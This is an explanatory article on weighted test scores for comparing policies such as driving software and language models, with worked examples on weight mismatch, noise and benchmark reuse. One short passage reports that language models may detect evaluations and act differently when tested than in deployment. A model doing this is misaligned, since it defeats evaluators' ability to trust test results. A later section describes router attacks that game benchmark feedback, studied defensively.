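# Weighted test scores for comparing policies, and what is lost when the weights do not match deployment

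## What a weighted test score is and how it ranks policies

A weighted test score is a single number that sums up how well a policy did on a set of test cases. A policy is any system that maps what it observes to what it does, such as a program that plays a racing game, the software that drives a car, or a language model that answers questions. Developers choosing which of several policies to release often run them all on the same test cases and release the one with the highest average result. The average may count all test cases equally or some more than others. Either way, someone has set a weight for each test case, and different weights can put a different policy first on the same results.

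Economists call this kind of weighted score a linear composite index. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) give the example of the Human Development Index, which in its traditional form averages a country's achievements in health, education and standard of living with equal weights. They work out when two countries would keep their order if the weights changed, and the same answer applies to policies.

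### The score

Much of the vocabulary for policies comes from *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), by Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, produces many capable policies during training, and someone has to choose which one players will meet. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues write that a developer would ideally build a test case for every conceivable situation and "rank each policy according to a weighted average of test case results". That is usually impractical, so the paper offers a method for choosing a few test cases to represent the rest.

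A test case is one unit of a test, the same for every policy: a weather condition, an opponent, a task, a question. The test-case result is the number a policy earns there. Where chance plays a part, testers run the case several times and take the average, so the result carries some sampling noise, which is a separate problem from the choice of weights. Write r_i(π) for the result of policy π on test case i. The weights w_1, …, w_n are non-negative numbers, one per test case, that sum to 1. The test score is then

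S_w(π) = Σ w_i r_i(π),

where the sum runs over all n test cases.

The set of all possible weight vectors is called the probability simplex. For two test cases it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. Each point in the triangle is one way of dividing the total weight among the three test cases. At each corner, one test case has all the weight. At the centre, the weights are equal, so the score is the plain average.

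This example compares two invented driving policies, A and B, in three test cases: a dry road, rain and fog. A policy's result in each case is the share of test drives it completes without a fault.

| | Dry | Rain | Fog | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.683 |
| Policy B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| A minus B | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.117 |

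With a third of the weight on each condition, B is ahead by almost 12 points. The rest of this discussion mostly uses the last row, because the difference between two test scores is the weighted average of the differences on the individual test cases: S_w(A) − S_w(B) = Σ w_i d_i, where d_i is A's result minus B's on test case i.

### What the table settles without weights

Without the last column, the table does not rank A against B. One is better on a dry road and the other in rain and fog, and the results don't show which conditions matter more. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it ranks some pairs but not others. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning theory. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew et al., 2014) points out that a policy has a separate value for each starting state, and that one policy can have a higher value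 than a second policy from one state but a lower value from another.

Two policies can be ranked without weights when one dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every test case and better on at least one. Policy P scores at least as high as policy Q under every weight vector if and only if P does at least as well as Q on every test case. Foster and colleagues prove this for composite indices in general.

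To prove this, suppose first that P does at least as well on every test case, so that no d_i is negative. The weights are also non-negative, so Σ w_i d_i is non-negative and P scores at least as high under every weight vector. Conversely, suppose that P scores at least as high under every weight vector, including those at the corners of the simplex. At the corner for test case i, the weight w_i is 1 and all others are 0, so the gap between the scores is d_i, which therefore cannot be negative. Every test case has such a corner, so P does at least as well on all of them.

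So a claim about infinitely many weight vectors can be checked with n comparisons, which anyone can make by looking at the table. A dominating policy scores strictly higher than the policy it dominates whenever every weight is positive, but the two tie if all the test cases on which it does better have zero weight.

### Where each policy wins

If neither policy dominates, some of the differences d_i are positive and some are negative. Each policy then wins at one or more corners, and in a region around each of those corners, because a small change in the weights changes the scores only a little. The boundary between the two policies' regions is the set of weights where the scores tie, Σ w_i d_i = 0. This is a straight line in the triangle, and a flat cut through the simplex when there are more test cases.

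A and B tie along the line 0.10 w_dry − 0.10 w_rain − 0.35 w_fog = 0. Dividing by 0.10 shows that A is ahead when the weight on dry roads exceeds the weight on rain plus 3.5 times the weight on fog. The line crosses the edge between dry and rain at the halfway point, and the edge between dry and fog where dry has 7/9 of the weight and fog 2/9. A wins in the triangle that this line cuts off at the dry corner, which is one ninth of the whole area. This fraction does not estimate how likely A is to be the better policy for a particular fleet. For a fleet in a desert, the right weights may well lie inside that triangle.

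With three or more policies, a policy that no other policy dominates may still not rank first under any weights. For example, a third policy, C, might score 0.88 on dry roads, 0.74 in rain and 0.50 in fog. It beats B on dry roads and beats A in rain and fog, so neither dominates it. But the average of A's and B's scores is 0.90 on dry roads, 0.75 in rain and 0.575 in fog, which is higher than C's score in all three conditions. Under any weights, the average of A's and B's weighted scores is therefore higher than C's weighted score, so at least one of them ranks above C.

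*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the set of policies that no other policy dominates the Pareto front, and the set of policies that come first under some weights the convex hull. C is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull. Whether this is a flaw of weighted scores depends on what else one may release. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that the two sets are the same once the candidates include policies that randomise. A system that tossed a coin before each drive to choose between A and B would get the midpoint of their results on average, and so would dominate C. But someone who wants the same behaviour on every drive has a reason to prefer C that no weights can express.

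### Frequency and importance

A weight can mean two different things. The first is a frequency. The deployment population is the collection of situations in which a policy will be used, and w_i is the share of that population that test case i represents. The test score is then the expected result on a situation drawn at random from the population. Morrill and colleagues write the score this way, as the expected result when a probability distribution picks the test case. Roijers and colleagues combine the values from different starting states in the same way, multiplying each value by the probability of starting in that state and adding the products.

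On the second reading, a weight measures how important a test case is. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection (Supplementary Material)*, describe the test score as the average result, "perhaps weighted by the relative importance of each test case". In an example from their main paper, some test cases penalise a racing car for leaving the track. The game's designers might later ask for cleaner driving, which would raise the weight on those cases, or allow riskier lines, which would lower it, even if players kept racing exactly as before.

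The two readings fit together if importance is frequency times stakes. Let p_i be the share of real use that falls on test case i, and v_i the worth of one unit of result there. The weights are then

w_i = p_i v_i / Σ p_j v_j,

where the division makes them sum to 1 again. Suppose 70% of drives are on dry roads, 20% in rain and 10% in fog. With those frequencies as weights A scores 0.845 and B 0.830. If a fault in fog does five times the harm of a fault elsewhere, the weights become 0.50, 0.14 and 0.36, A drops to 0.718 and B to 0.807. Now B is ahead, on the same roads and with the same results.

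Changing the weights also changes what the score means. When the weights are frequencies, 0.830 is a forecast that B will complete 83% of its drives without a fault. The 0.807 is not a forecast of B's success rate, because it counts every foggy drive five times. It also depends on that factor of five, which no traffic survey could supply.

People disagree about where such factors should come from. Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing importance weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing between real alternatives. Their example is a new railway line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. One could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, but a committee whose members want different things may never agree on a figure. Roijers and colleagues would rather discard any policy that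 no set of weights would make best, and let people choose among the rest. This eases the discomfort of naming numbers, but, as they accept, choosing one policy still means trading off the objectives somehow. If people do that only in their heads, others can't see the trade-off as they could with written weights.

### What any weighted average assumes

Both readings need results in comparable units. Using the same unit for every condition is not enough, because a step of a given size must also be worth the same wherever on the scale it occurs. Suppose the testers report the expected number of drives per fault instead of the share of drives without one. A result of 0.95 becomes 20, and 0.85 becomes 6.7. The order of the two policies stays the same in each weather condition, but A now has 20, 3.3 and 1.7, with an average of 8.3, and B has 6.7, 5 and 4, with an average of 5.2. Equal weights now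 favour A. Foster and colleagues observe that dominance, by contrast, survives any rescaling that keeps the order within each dimension, so it makes sense even for results that are only rankings.

An average also lets good results in one condition offset bad results in another, at a rate set by the weights. With equal weights, ten points gained on a dry road cancel ten points lost in fog. Sometimes that is what people want, but if a car must be tolerable in every kind of weather, they need a minimum score for each condition instead. Roijers and colleagues treat such constraints as a different kind of objective, since a policy that misses one ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. A minimum of 0.50 in each condition rules out policy A. No single weight vector can reproduce a rule like that for all three conditions.

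The same trade-off can occur within the result for a single test case. In *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm that moves four objects from a basket to a counter. Each object earns 0.8 points if the arm lifts it but fails to set it down properly, and 1.0 if the arm places it correctly. Finishing the whole job earns one more point, and the total is divided by five. An arm that always lifts all four objects but places none of them averages 0.64, the same as an arm that finishes the job in 64% of its attempts and lifts nothing in the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that the completion rate cannot be calculated from the average score alone.

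### Plain averages have weights too

It is tempting to think that one can avoid all this by simply averaging. But a plain average needs a unit to average over, and the choice of unit is a choice of weights. Robotics papers show it clearly, because a robot attempts each task many times and the number of attempts, or episodes, often differs from task to task. If task g has N_g episodes and a success rate r_g, pooling all the episodes gives

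Σ w_g r_g, with w_g = N_g / Σ N_j,

while averaging the task rates gives every one of G tasks the weight 1/G. Zhao and colleagues, who set out both formulas, call them different estimands, that is, answers to different questions. A small invented example shows that the answers can disagree about the winner.

| | Grasping (300 episodes) | Opening a drawer (100 episodes) | All episodes pooled | Mean of the two tasks |
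|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot X | 90% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Robot Y | 80% | 72% | 78% | 76% |

Pooling puts three quarters of the weight on grasping, and X comes first. If both tasks count the same, Y does.

Real tests have gaps of this size. In SimplerEnv, a simulator for robot arms, one system tested by Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 57.1%, 83.7%, 86.8% and 50.3% of attempts on four tasks. The paper reports an average of 76.4%, which is consistent with weighting the tasks by the simulator's official episode counts, whereas the plain mean is 69.5%. The choice of weights also affects the measured benefit of the paper's own training method, which adds 3.0 points to the reported average and 5.4 points to the plain mean.

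Evaluators seldom choose episode counts to reflect how important each task is. *VideoVLA* (2025), which used the same simulator, lists 300 trials for picking up a can, 240 for moving one object near another, 216 for opening and closing a drawer, and 108 for putting an apple into a drawer. Pooling those trials would give the can task 35% of the weight and the apple task 12.5%. In a second setting of the same test, the counts are 825 and 189, so the can task would weigh more than four times as much as the apple task. The easiest remedy is to give every task the same number of episodes. *RoboAware* (2026) did this, with ten runs per task and 1,000 in all, so averaging over episodes gives the same score as averaging over tasks. However, its tasks come from three test suites of unequal size, so weighting the suites equally gives a different average from weighting the tasks equally.

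*AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, gives equal weight to each of its six occupational domains, not to each task. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23, so one human-resources task counts about twice as much as one procurement task. The stated reason is that an agent ready for production must be competent in every domain. Equal weights only weakly enforce this, because an agent that scored zero on every human-resources task could still score 83 out of 100.

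METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems on 228 software tasks that fall into 79 families of related tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared statistical models that predict which of these tasks an AI system will solve. They used three schemes to weight the prediction errors. The first gives all tasks equal weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts 16 times as much as a family of one. The second gives all families equal weight. The third, which METR itself uses, falls between these two. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so the family of 16 counts four times as much as the family of one. Combining the three schemes with four measures of error gave 12 comparisons, and in 11 of them a simpler variant of METR's original model predicted better than the original. The exception was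 a measure of error for predictions near 50%, with all tasks weighted equally. Under either of the other two schemes, the same measure favoured the simpler variant.

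## How wrong weights mislead a comparison

With equal weights, policy B beats policy A in the driving example by almost 12 points. But suppose the operator runs the cars in a dry region, where 90% of drives are on dry roads, 8% in rain and 2% in fog. With those shares as weights, A scores 0.919 and B 0.844. An operator who relied on the equal-weight average would choose the wrong policy, even though every result in the table is correct. The size of the error depends on how far the weights are from the true shares and how much the difference between the policies varies across test cases.

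### The error in the gap

Let w be the test's weights and p the deployment weights, which are the shares of real use. Write D_w for A's score minus B's score under w, and D_p for the same gap under p. Both gaps are weighted sums of the same differences d_i, so subtracting one from the other gives

D_w − D_p = Σ (w_i − p_i) d_i.

| | Dry | Rain | Fog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, w | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
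| Deployment weights, p | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 1 |
| w − p | −0.567 | 0.253 | 0.313 | 0 |
| A minus B, d | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.35 | |
| (w − p) × d | −0.057 | −0.025 | −0.110 | −0.192 |

The test shows A behind by 0.117 when it is really ahead by 0.075, an error of 0.192. More than half of that error comes from fog, which has a third of the weight in the test but makes up only a fiftieth of the drives.

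A's score is off by even more, 0.236, while B's is off by 0.044. Equal weights make the region look harder than it is for both policies, and the error they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If A's lead over B were the same in every condition, the two errors would be equal and would cancel completely. Test scores can therefore be far from every policy's actual success rate and still rank the policies correctly.

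Someone who knows p only roughly can still put a limit on the error. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the total surplus, where w is larger than p, equals the total deficit, where w is smaller. That total is

T = ½ Σ |w_i − p_i|.

Statisticians call T the total variation distance. It is the share of the weight that one would have to move to turn w into p. The error is largest when all the surplus falls on the test case at one extreme of d and all the deficit on the test case at the other extreme. Hence

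|D_w − D_p| ≤ T × (max d − min d).

In the example, T is 0.567 and the spread of d is 0.45, so the bound is 0.255. The actual error is smaller because some of the surplus weight is on rain, where B's lead is smaller than in fog.

The bound also shows how much weight can shift with B still guaranteed to lead. B leads by 0.117 under equal weights, and 0.117 divided by 0.45 is 0.26, so B stays ahead in any region whose weather mix can be matched by moving less than 26% of the weight from equal shares. A dominating policy never falls behind, even where the bound would allow it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies the same idea to the difficulty of questions, using a distance that counts both how much weight moves and how far it moves.

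### What the wrong choice costs

An error in the gap matters to the operator only if it changes which policy the operator releases. Let a be the policy that comes first under w, and b the policy that comes first under p. Releasing a instead of b costs

L = S_p(b) − S_p(a).

On the test, a was ahead of b by some margin m = S_w(a) − S_w(b), which is zero or more. Adding the two lines gives

L + m = Σ (p_i − w_i)(r_i(b) − r_i(a)).

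The right-hand side is the error in the gap between these two policies, so the bound above applies to it. Since m is not negative, L can't exceed that bound either. Here the error is 0.192 and B's margin on the test was 0.117, so the loss is 0.192 − 0.117 = 0.075. Subtracting the same margin from the bound gives a maximum possible loss of 0.138.

With many candidates, the person choosing doesn't know which one is b, but can calculate the bound for the test's winner against each rival and use the largest. If results lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two policies lies between −1 and 1, so the loss is at most 2T. If a tenth of the weight is misplaced, the loss is at most 0.2. It is usually much smaller, because policies tend to do poorly on the same cases. A rank reversal between two policies that perform almost equally in real use causes almost no loss, so the number of reversals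 is a poor measure of harm.

### Where the order flips

The operator may know the direction in which the test's weights are wrong without knowing the exact shares. One can then move gradually from w to p, using the weights (1 − t)w + tp, and look for the point where the order changes. The gap moves in a straight line from D_w to D_p, and it reaches zero at

t = D_w / (D_w − D_p).

If the two gaps have the same sign, the line doesn't cross zero between w and p, so the policies stay in the same order. In the example, t = −0.117 / −0.192 = 0.61, so the policies tie 61% of the way from equal weights to the region's mix, at about 68% dry roads, 18% rain and 14% fog. The operator can see that A is the better choice for this region without an exact count of foggy days.

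When nobody knows the direction, a common alternative is to draw weights at random. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) does this for ratings of positioning, navigation and timing systems, each an average of seven sub-scores. It draws weight vectors uniformly from the simplex and reports how often the winner differs from the most frequent winner. For the two driving policies, that figure would be 11%, the share of the triangle in which A wins, even though A suits the dry region better. The study also draws weights progressively closer to equal, which would make A's wins even rarer.

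### When a failure in fog costs more

The scores of 0.919 and 0.844 count every fault the same. In 1,000 drives in the dry region, the two policies would commit these faults on average:

| Faults per 1,000 drives | Dry | Rain | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 45 | 24 | 12 | 81 |
| Policy B | 135 | 16 | 5 | 156 |

Suppose a fault in fog costs k times as much as any other fault, perhaps because it tends to end in a collision instead of a missed turn. A's total cost is then 69 + 12k and B's is 151 + 5k, which are equal when k = 82/7, or about 11.7. If a fault in fog costs 50 times as much, A's total is 669 and B's is 401, so the operator should choose B after all. B also came out ahead under equal weights, but only by luck, because nobody chose those weights with the cost of a crash in mind. The exact value of k is worth arguing about only if it may be near 12, since B is the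 better choice whether k is 20 or 500.

A crossover can also happen when the stakes rise equally for every task. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, supposes that users of an AI system lose something in proportion to its error on a task, plus a penalty in proportion to the square of that error. One provider, H, has the smaller average error, m_H < m_L, but makes more of the very large errors, so its average squared error is worse, v_H > v_L. The variable q falls as the stakes rise, and φ sets the size of the penalty. A user's expected value from a provider is then 1 − m/q − φv/q², and the two providers tie at

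q* = φ(v_H − v_L) / (m_L − m_H).

Users with lower stakes (q above q*) prefer H, and users with higher stakes prefer L. As q falls, the squared term grows faster than the other term, so tasks with large errors come to dominate the comparison. This result is a theorem about a stylised model and does not rest on data.

Gans also gives a reason why equal weights might make a system look better than it is. If a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the model, a long span is a region of tasks that the system's knowledge covers poorly, and a benchmark that tests each region once gives long and short spans equal weight. The average error users encounter is therefore (1 + CV²) times the benchmark's figure, where CV is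 the standard deviation of the region sizes divided by their mean. This argument assumes that the biggest regions are also the weakest. In the driving example the opposite holds, since the most common condition is the easiest.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Wrong shares are the easiest mismatch to repair. If the testers kept each policy's result on each test case, anyone with those results can recompute the scores with better weights, without more test drives. The overall scores alone, 0.683 for A and 0.800 for B, are not enough to do this. For language models, Gans suggests estimating the weights from usage logs or other records of what people ask, and publishing a reweighted score for a few typical uses, such as consumer chat, office work and coding.

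Other mismatches cannot be detected from the stored results. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) study a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. They measure three possible causes of such a drop separately because the remedies differ. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whom the model often misclassified in West Virginia. People with the same recorded characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland. Maryland may also have kinds of people who were rare or absent in the West Virginia data. Reweighting the old data can help with the first cause, but the other two may require new data from Maryland or different information about each person. The diagnosis also requires some labelled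 data from Maryland.

The same division applies to a test of finished policies. Suppose that some of the operator's drives take place in snow, which the test left out. Reweighting the other conditions can't show how either policy performs in snow, but the effect of the omission is limited. If snow makes up 5% of drives, A's lead of 0.075 on the other 95% contributes 0.071 to the overall gap. B would have to beat A in snow by 1.43 to overturn that, and two success rates can't differ by more than 1. Snow can reverse the order only if its share is above about 7%. That limit holds when all faults are equally serious. If faults in snow are much more serious, a much smaller share is enough.

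Even with the right weights, a score can mislead if a policy performs differently in the test than in deployment. If the dry test roads were quieter than real ones, A might complete only 86% of its dry drives in real traffic, compared with 95% in the test. Its score would then fall from 0.919 to 0.838, just below B's. Reweighting the old test results could not have revealed this drop.

Testing language models adds a mismatch that a road test doesn't have, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions, since a model may behave well because it is under evaluation, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports signs that models recognised a test 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests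 as in production traffic. In tests that simulated deployment, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. These rates don't show how often a model then acts differently. Where it does, the remedy is a more realistic test.

### How reweighting magnifies noise

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: enough samples to tell a real difference from noise, inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items. Reweighting can make the inputs more representative, but often at the price of more noise. If testers run test case i n_i times, and the results of single runs on it have standard deviation s_i, the standard error of the test score is

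SE = √( Σ w_i² s_i² / n_i ),

provided the runs are independent. For a pass-or-fail result, s_i² is r_i(1 − r_i). Squaring the weights means that a heavy weight on a case with few runs can dominate the whole sum.

Suppose the testers gave each policy 1,000 drives in the region's proportions (900 on dry roads, 80 in rain and 20 in fog) and got the results shown in the original table.

| Weights | A's score minus B's | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
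|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of drives | 0.075 | 0.014 | 5.4 |
| Same, with faults in fog counted 50 times | −0.135 | 0.074 | 1.8 |

The gap in the second row is almost twice as large and much less certain. Counting faults in fog 50 times puts 51% of the weight on 2% of the drives. B's standard error rises from 1.1 points to 4.9, and the 20 foggy drives account for about 99% of its variance. An operator who cares most about fog would be choosing B based largely on 20 drives by each policy.

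A quick check for this problem is the effective sample size, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) defines as (Σ W)² / Σ W², where W is the weight on each result. If each foggy drive has a weight of 50 and every other drive has a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1,980² / 50,980, or about 77, so the 1,000 drives give roughly as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. The figure is approximate because the formula treats all drives as equally variable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also reports the largest share of the total weight on any one result, which shows when a score depends on a single lucky or unlucky run.

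Testers who know the weights in advance can avoid most of this. The standard error is smallest for a given budget when the number of runs on each case is proportional to w_i s_i / √c_i, where c_i is the cost of one run. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, samples 5% of each category to estimate the variances, then allocates the remaining budget by this rule. For B, with faults in fog counted 50 times and equal costs per drive, the rule assigns about 550 of the 1,000 drives to fog and cuts the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.3. But testers have to plan this allocation before testing, and reweighting is attractive because people can do it afterwards.

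Even 4.9 points may be an underestimate, because the formula assumes that the drives are independent, and 20 foggy drives on the same stretch of road provide little evidence about driving in fog elsewhere. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population, and calculates how the standard errors change when the questions come in related groups. On two popular benchmarks, the standard errors that allow for grouping could be more than three times as large as those that ignore it.

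### Letting users choose the weights

If different users need different weights, a benchmark could publish its results by category and let each user weight them. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this for LMArena, a website where people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, far more than most users would need.

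Model rankings varied widely by category. The rank correlation between each category's ranking and the overall leaderboard, where 1 means the same order, was above 0.93 for server and storage questions but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics.

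In the tool, a user selects categories from a tree, reads sample prompts to check that they resemble their own work, sets a weight for each category and watches the ranking change. Jung and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a tutoring app for teenagers, which would drop software development, remove material too advanced for its pupils and give more weight to explanations suited to them. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead bases the weights on a person's or company's past prompts. It trains a model to predict a leaderboard for each prompt, then combines the predictions. Users no longer have to guess their own needs, but they must trust predicted results, whereas the category tool uses recorded votes.

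The evidence that people choose better models this way is thin. Jung and colleagues interviewed ten people with AI experience for 45 minutes each and concluded that the tool helped participants understand the rankings, but they did not test whether the models users picked did better at those users' work. Narrow categories also bring back noise. The researchers settled on 400 fine-grained topics because narrower ones would have described the prompts more precisely but left too few votes in each to separate the models.

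New weights also can't change what the votes measure. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to mathematical questions. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters preferred the right one only 74% of the time. A user who puts all the weight on mathematics still gets a ranking based on which answers people liked.

Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can also present any policy that comes first under some set of weights as the winner. In the driving example, a salesman for either policy could pick a weather mix that favors it. Buyers can protect themselves by writing down their weights before they look at the results.

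### Reusing one dataset under many weightings

Users who only look up rankings do little to make the scores less accurate. If developers built the models without seeing the test results, and each measured result is within two points of its true value, then every weighted average of those results is also within two points of its true value. The scores can become misleading when developers use the published rankings to build their next models and submit those to the same test, because the developers can gradually learn what suits that test's particular questions.

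With a single ranking, the Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in 2015, limits this by announcing a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin. If the margin is 0.1, scores between 0 and 1 leave room for only about ten improvements, so developers learn little. The number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submitted models.

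*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows how this protection weakens when users can choose the weights. In one example, converted from losses to scores, three models arrive in turn and score (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) on two criteria. The second model takes the lead under equal weights, and the third leads when all the weight is on the second criterion. Each model is a new winner under some weights, and each announcement of a winner reveals a little more about the hidden questions. The paper defines frontier capacity as the largest possible number of such winners, counting only models that win by a set margin under some permitted weights. When users may choose any weights, this number can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

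Their main theorem concerns the number of test questions needed, in the worst case, to keep track of the best score under every weighting. With k submissions and any fixed number of criteria, the number of questions still grows with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of questions grows with √k, as fast as if the benchmark had to score every submission accurately. If submissions rise from 10,000 to a million, log k grows by half and √k grows tenfold. The result holds even when everyone fixes the weights in advance. A similar lower bound holds when the benchmark reports only an approximately best model and no scores.

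Allouah and Duchi also propose a method, the Frontier Ladder, whose data requirement comes close to this limit. It keeps a new model's results only if they clearly improve on the best score under at least one permitted weighting, and it adds random noise to what it releases. It has to cover all the permitted weightings because a model that looks useless to the current user may be the best choice for a later one.

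To test whether real benchmarks are vulnerable, the researchers attacked four, using stored results for existing language models. In each attack, they submitted thousands of routers, which are rules that randomly send each question to one of two models. They kept the routers that seemed to do well based on the feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final router. They counted this router as a false winner if it beat all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-back questions.

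| Feedback to the attacker | Average rate of false winners | Range over the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score only | 48.5% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Task-by-task results of routers that no earlier submission dominates | 95.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

The final router did not come first on the held-back questions in any trial. These trials were deliberate attacks with 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, far from how most developers work. An earlier study of ordinary practice, covering over a hundred competitions on the machine-learning contest website Kaggle, found little severe overfitting. But Allouah and Duchi caution that experience with a single score may not carry over to many scores.

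Benchmark owners can reduce the risk by restricting the weights. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, ten criteria and a margin of 0.1 allow at most 101 new winners, and the data requirement reaches the √k scale only when the number of criteria is of the same order as the number of submissions. However, users who need a mixture of criteria can no longer get a ranking based on that mixture. Researchers do not yet know whether ordinary development needs such limits. To find out, they would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check the gains on fresh questions.

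## A racing game: choosing two test races out of 46

Collecting test results can take a lot of resources, even though reweighting them afterwards takes almost none. Morrill and colleagues faced this problem with Gran Turismo 7, a realistic PlayStation racing game. Each possible opponent is a test case, because a driver that beats one rival may lose to another with a different style.

The researchers had 46 policies: 43 checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run and three of the game's built-in drivers. They raced each pair 20 times from a side-by-side standing start, with the cars swapping sides for half of the races. The 1,035 pairs required 20,700 races in total. Each new checkpoint would need 920 more races for a full score, but only 40 if two opponents could stand in for all 46.

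Developers have to choose those two opponents before they have trained the policies they will test. The game's designers may also change the weights, which would change the full score that the small test is supposed to match. Morrill and colleagues designed RPOSST ("robust population optimization for a small set of test cases") for this problem. The method looks for a few test cases, and weights for them, that keep the small test's score close to the full score even for the policies and weights that are hardest to match.

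### From a table of results to a game

The developers first run a group of tuning policies on every test case in the pool. The results fill a matrix A, in which A_ij is the average result of tuning policy j on test case i. The developers also write down one or more sets of target weights, σ, each of which defines a full test score that the designers might want. The small test has m test cases and its own weights, σ̂, which are zero for every case it leaves out. For each tuning policy, the loss is the gap between the two scores:

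ℓ(σ̂; j, σ) = | Σ σ̂_i A_ij − Σ σ_i A_ij |.

The small test's weights don't have to resemble the target weights. An opponent the designers consider unimportant can still get a heavy weight if results against it closely track results against many others.

The developers then give a probability to each pair of a tuning policy and a set of target weights. If they don't know whether the next policies will be aggressive or polite, for example, they can include both kinds among the tuning policies and make them equally likely. The program then plays many rounds of a game between two parts of itself, a test-builder and an adversary:

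1. The test-builder sets the weights of a small test.
2. The program draws N pairs of a tuning policy and target weights at random.
3. The adversary keeps the k pairs with the largest loss.
4. The test-builder pays the average loss on those k pairs and adjusts its weights to reduce it.

Morrill and colleagues took this k-of-N game from Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling. k and N control how pessimistic the test-builder has to be. If k equals N, the adversary has no choice to make, and the test-builder minimises the ordinary average error. If k is 1 and N is 100, only the worst of 100 pairs counts.

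In 37% of rounds, none of the 100 random draws comes from the worst 1% of pairs. But as N grows with k/N fixed at 1%, the penalty approaches the average loss over exactly the worst 1%. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). When the number of possible pairs is finite, the program can calculate CVaR without random draws by sorting all the pairs from highest loss to lowest and taking them in order until their probabilities add up to 1%.

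### One round by hand

The test-builder adjusts its weights by a rule called regret matching⁺. The regret for a test case measures how much better the test-builder would have done by moving all the weight to that case. The program keeps a running total of the regrets for each test case, never lets a total fall below zero, and makes the weights proportional to the totals:

q_i ← max(0, q_i + v_i − Σ σ̂_h v_h), then σ̂_i = q_i / Σ q_h.

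Here v_i is the payoff for putting weight on test case i. It is positive if more weight on that case would reduce the average loss on the adversary's k pairs, and negative if more weight would increase that loss. If all the totals are zero, as they are at the start, the weights are equal.

In the following invented example, three policies race three opponents, and each result is the share of races won. The designers are considering two sets of target weights. One weights the opponents equally, and the other is a harder mix, with 0.2 on the slow opponent, 0.3 on the medium one and 0.5 on the fast one. The small test uses only the slow and fast opponents.

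| | Policy J | Policy K | Policy L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow opponent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Medium opponent | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Fast opponent | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Full score, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Full score, harder mix | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Small test before the round (1/2 slow, 1/2 fast) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Small test after the round (1/3 slow, 2/3 fast) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

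Suppose both running totals are 0.9 after earlier rounds, so each opponent has half the weight. The program draws four pairs: J with the harder mix, K with equal weights, and L with each set of weights. The losses are 0.18 for J, 0.10 for K, 0.09 for L with the harder mix, and zero for L with equal weights. With k = 2, the adversary keeps the J and K pairs.

Both of those policies score too high on the small test. On average, they win 75% of their races against the slow opponent and 15% against the fast one, so the payoffs are −0.75 and −0.15. The weighted average payoff is −0.45, which makes the regrets −0.30 for the slow opponent and +0.30 for the fast one. The totals become 0.6 and 1.2, and the new weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

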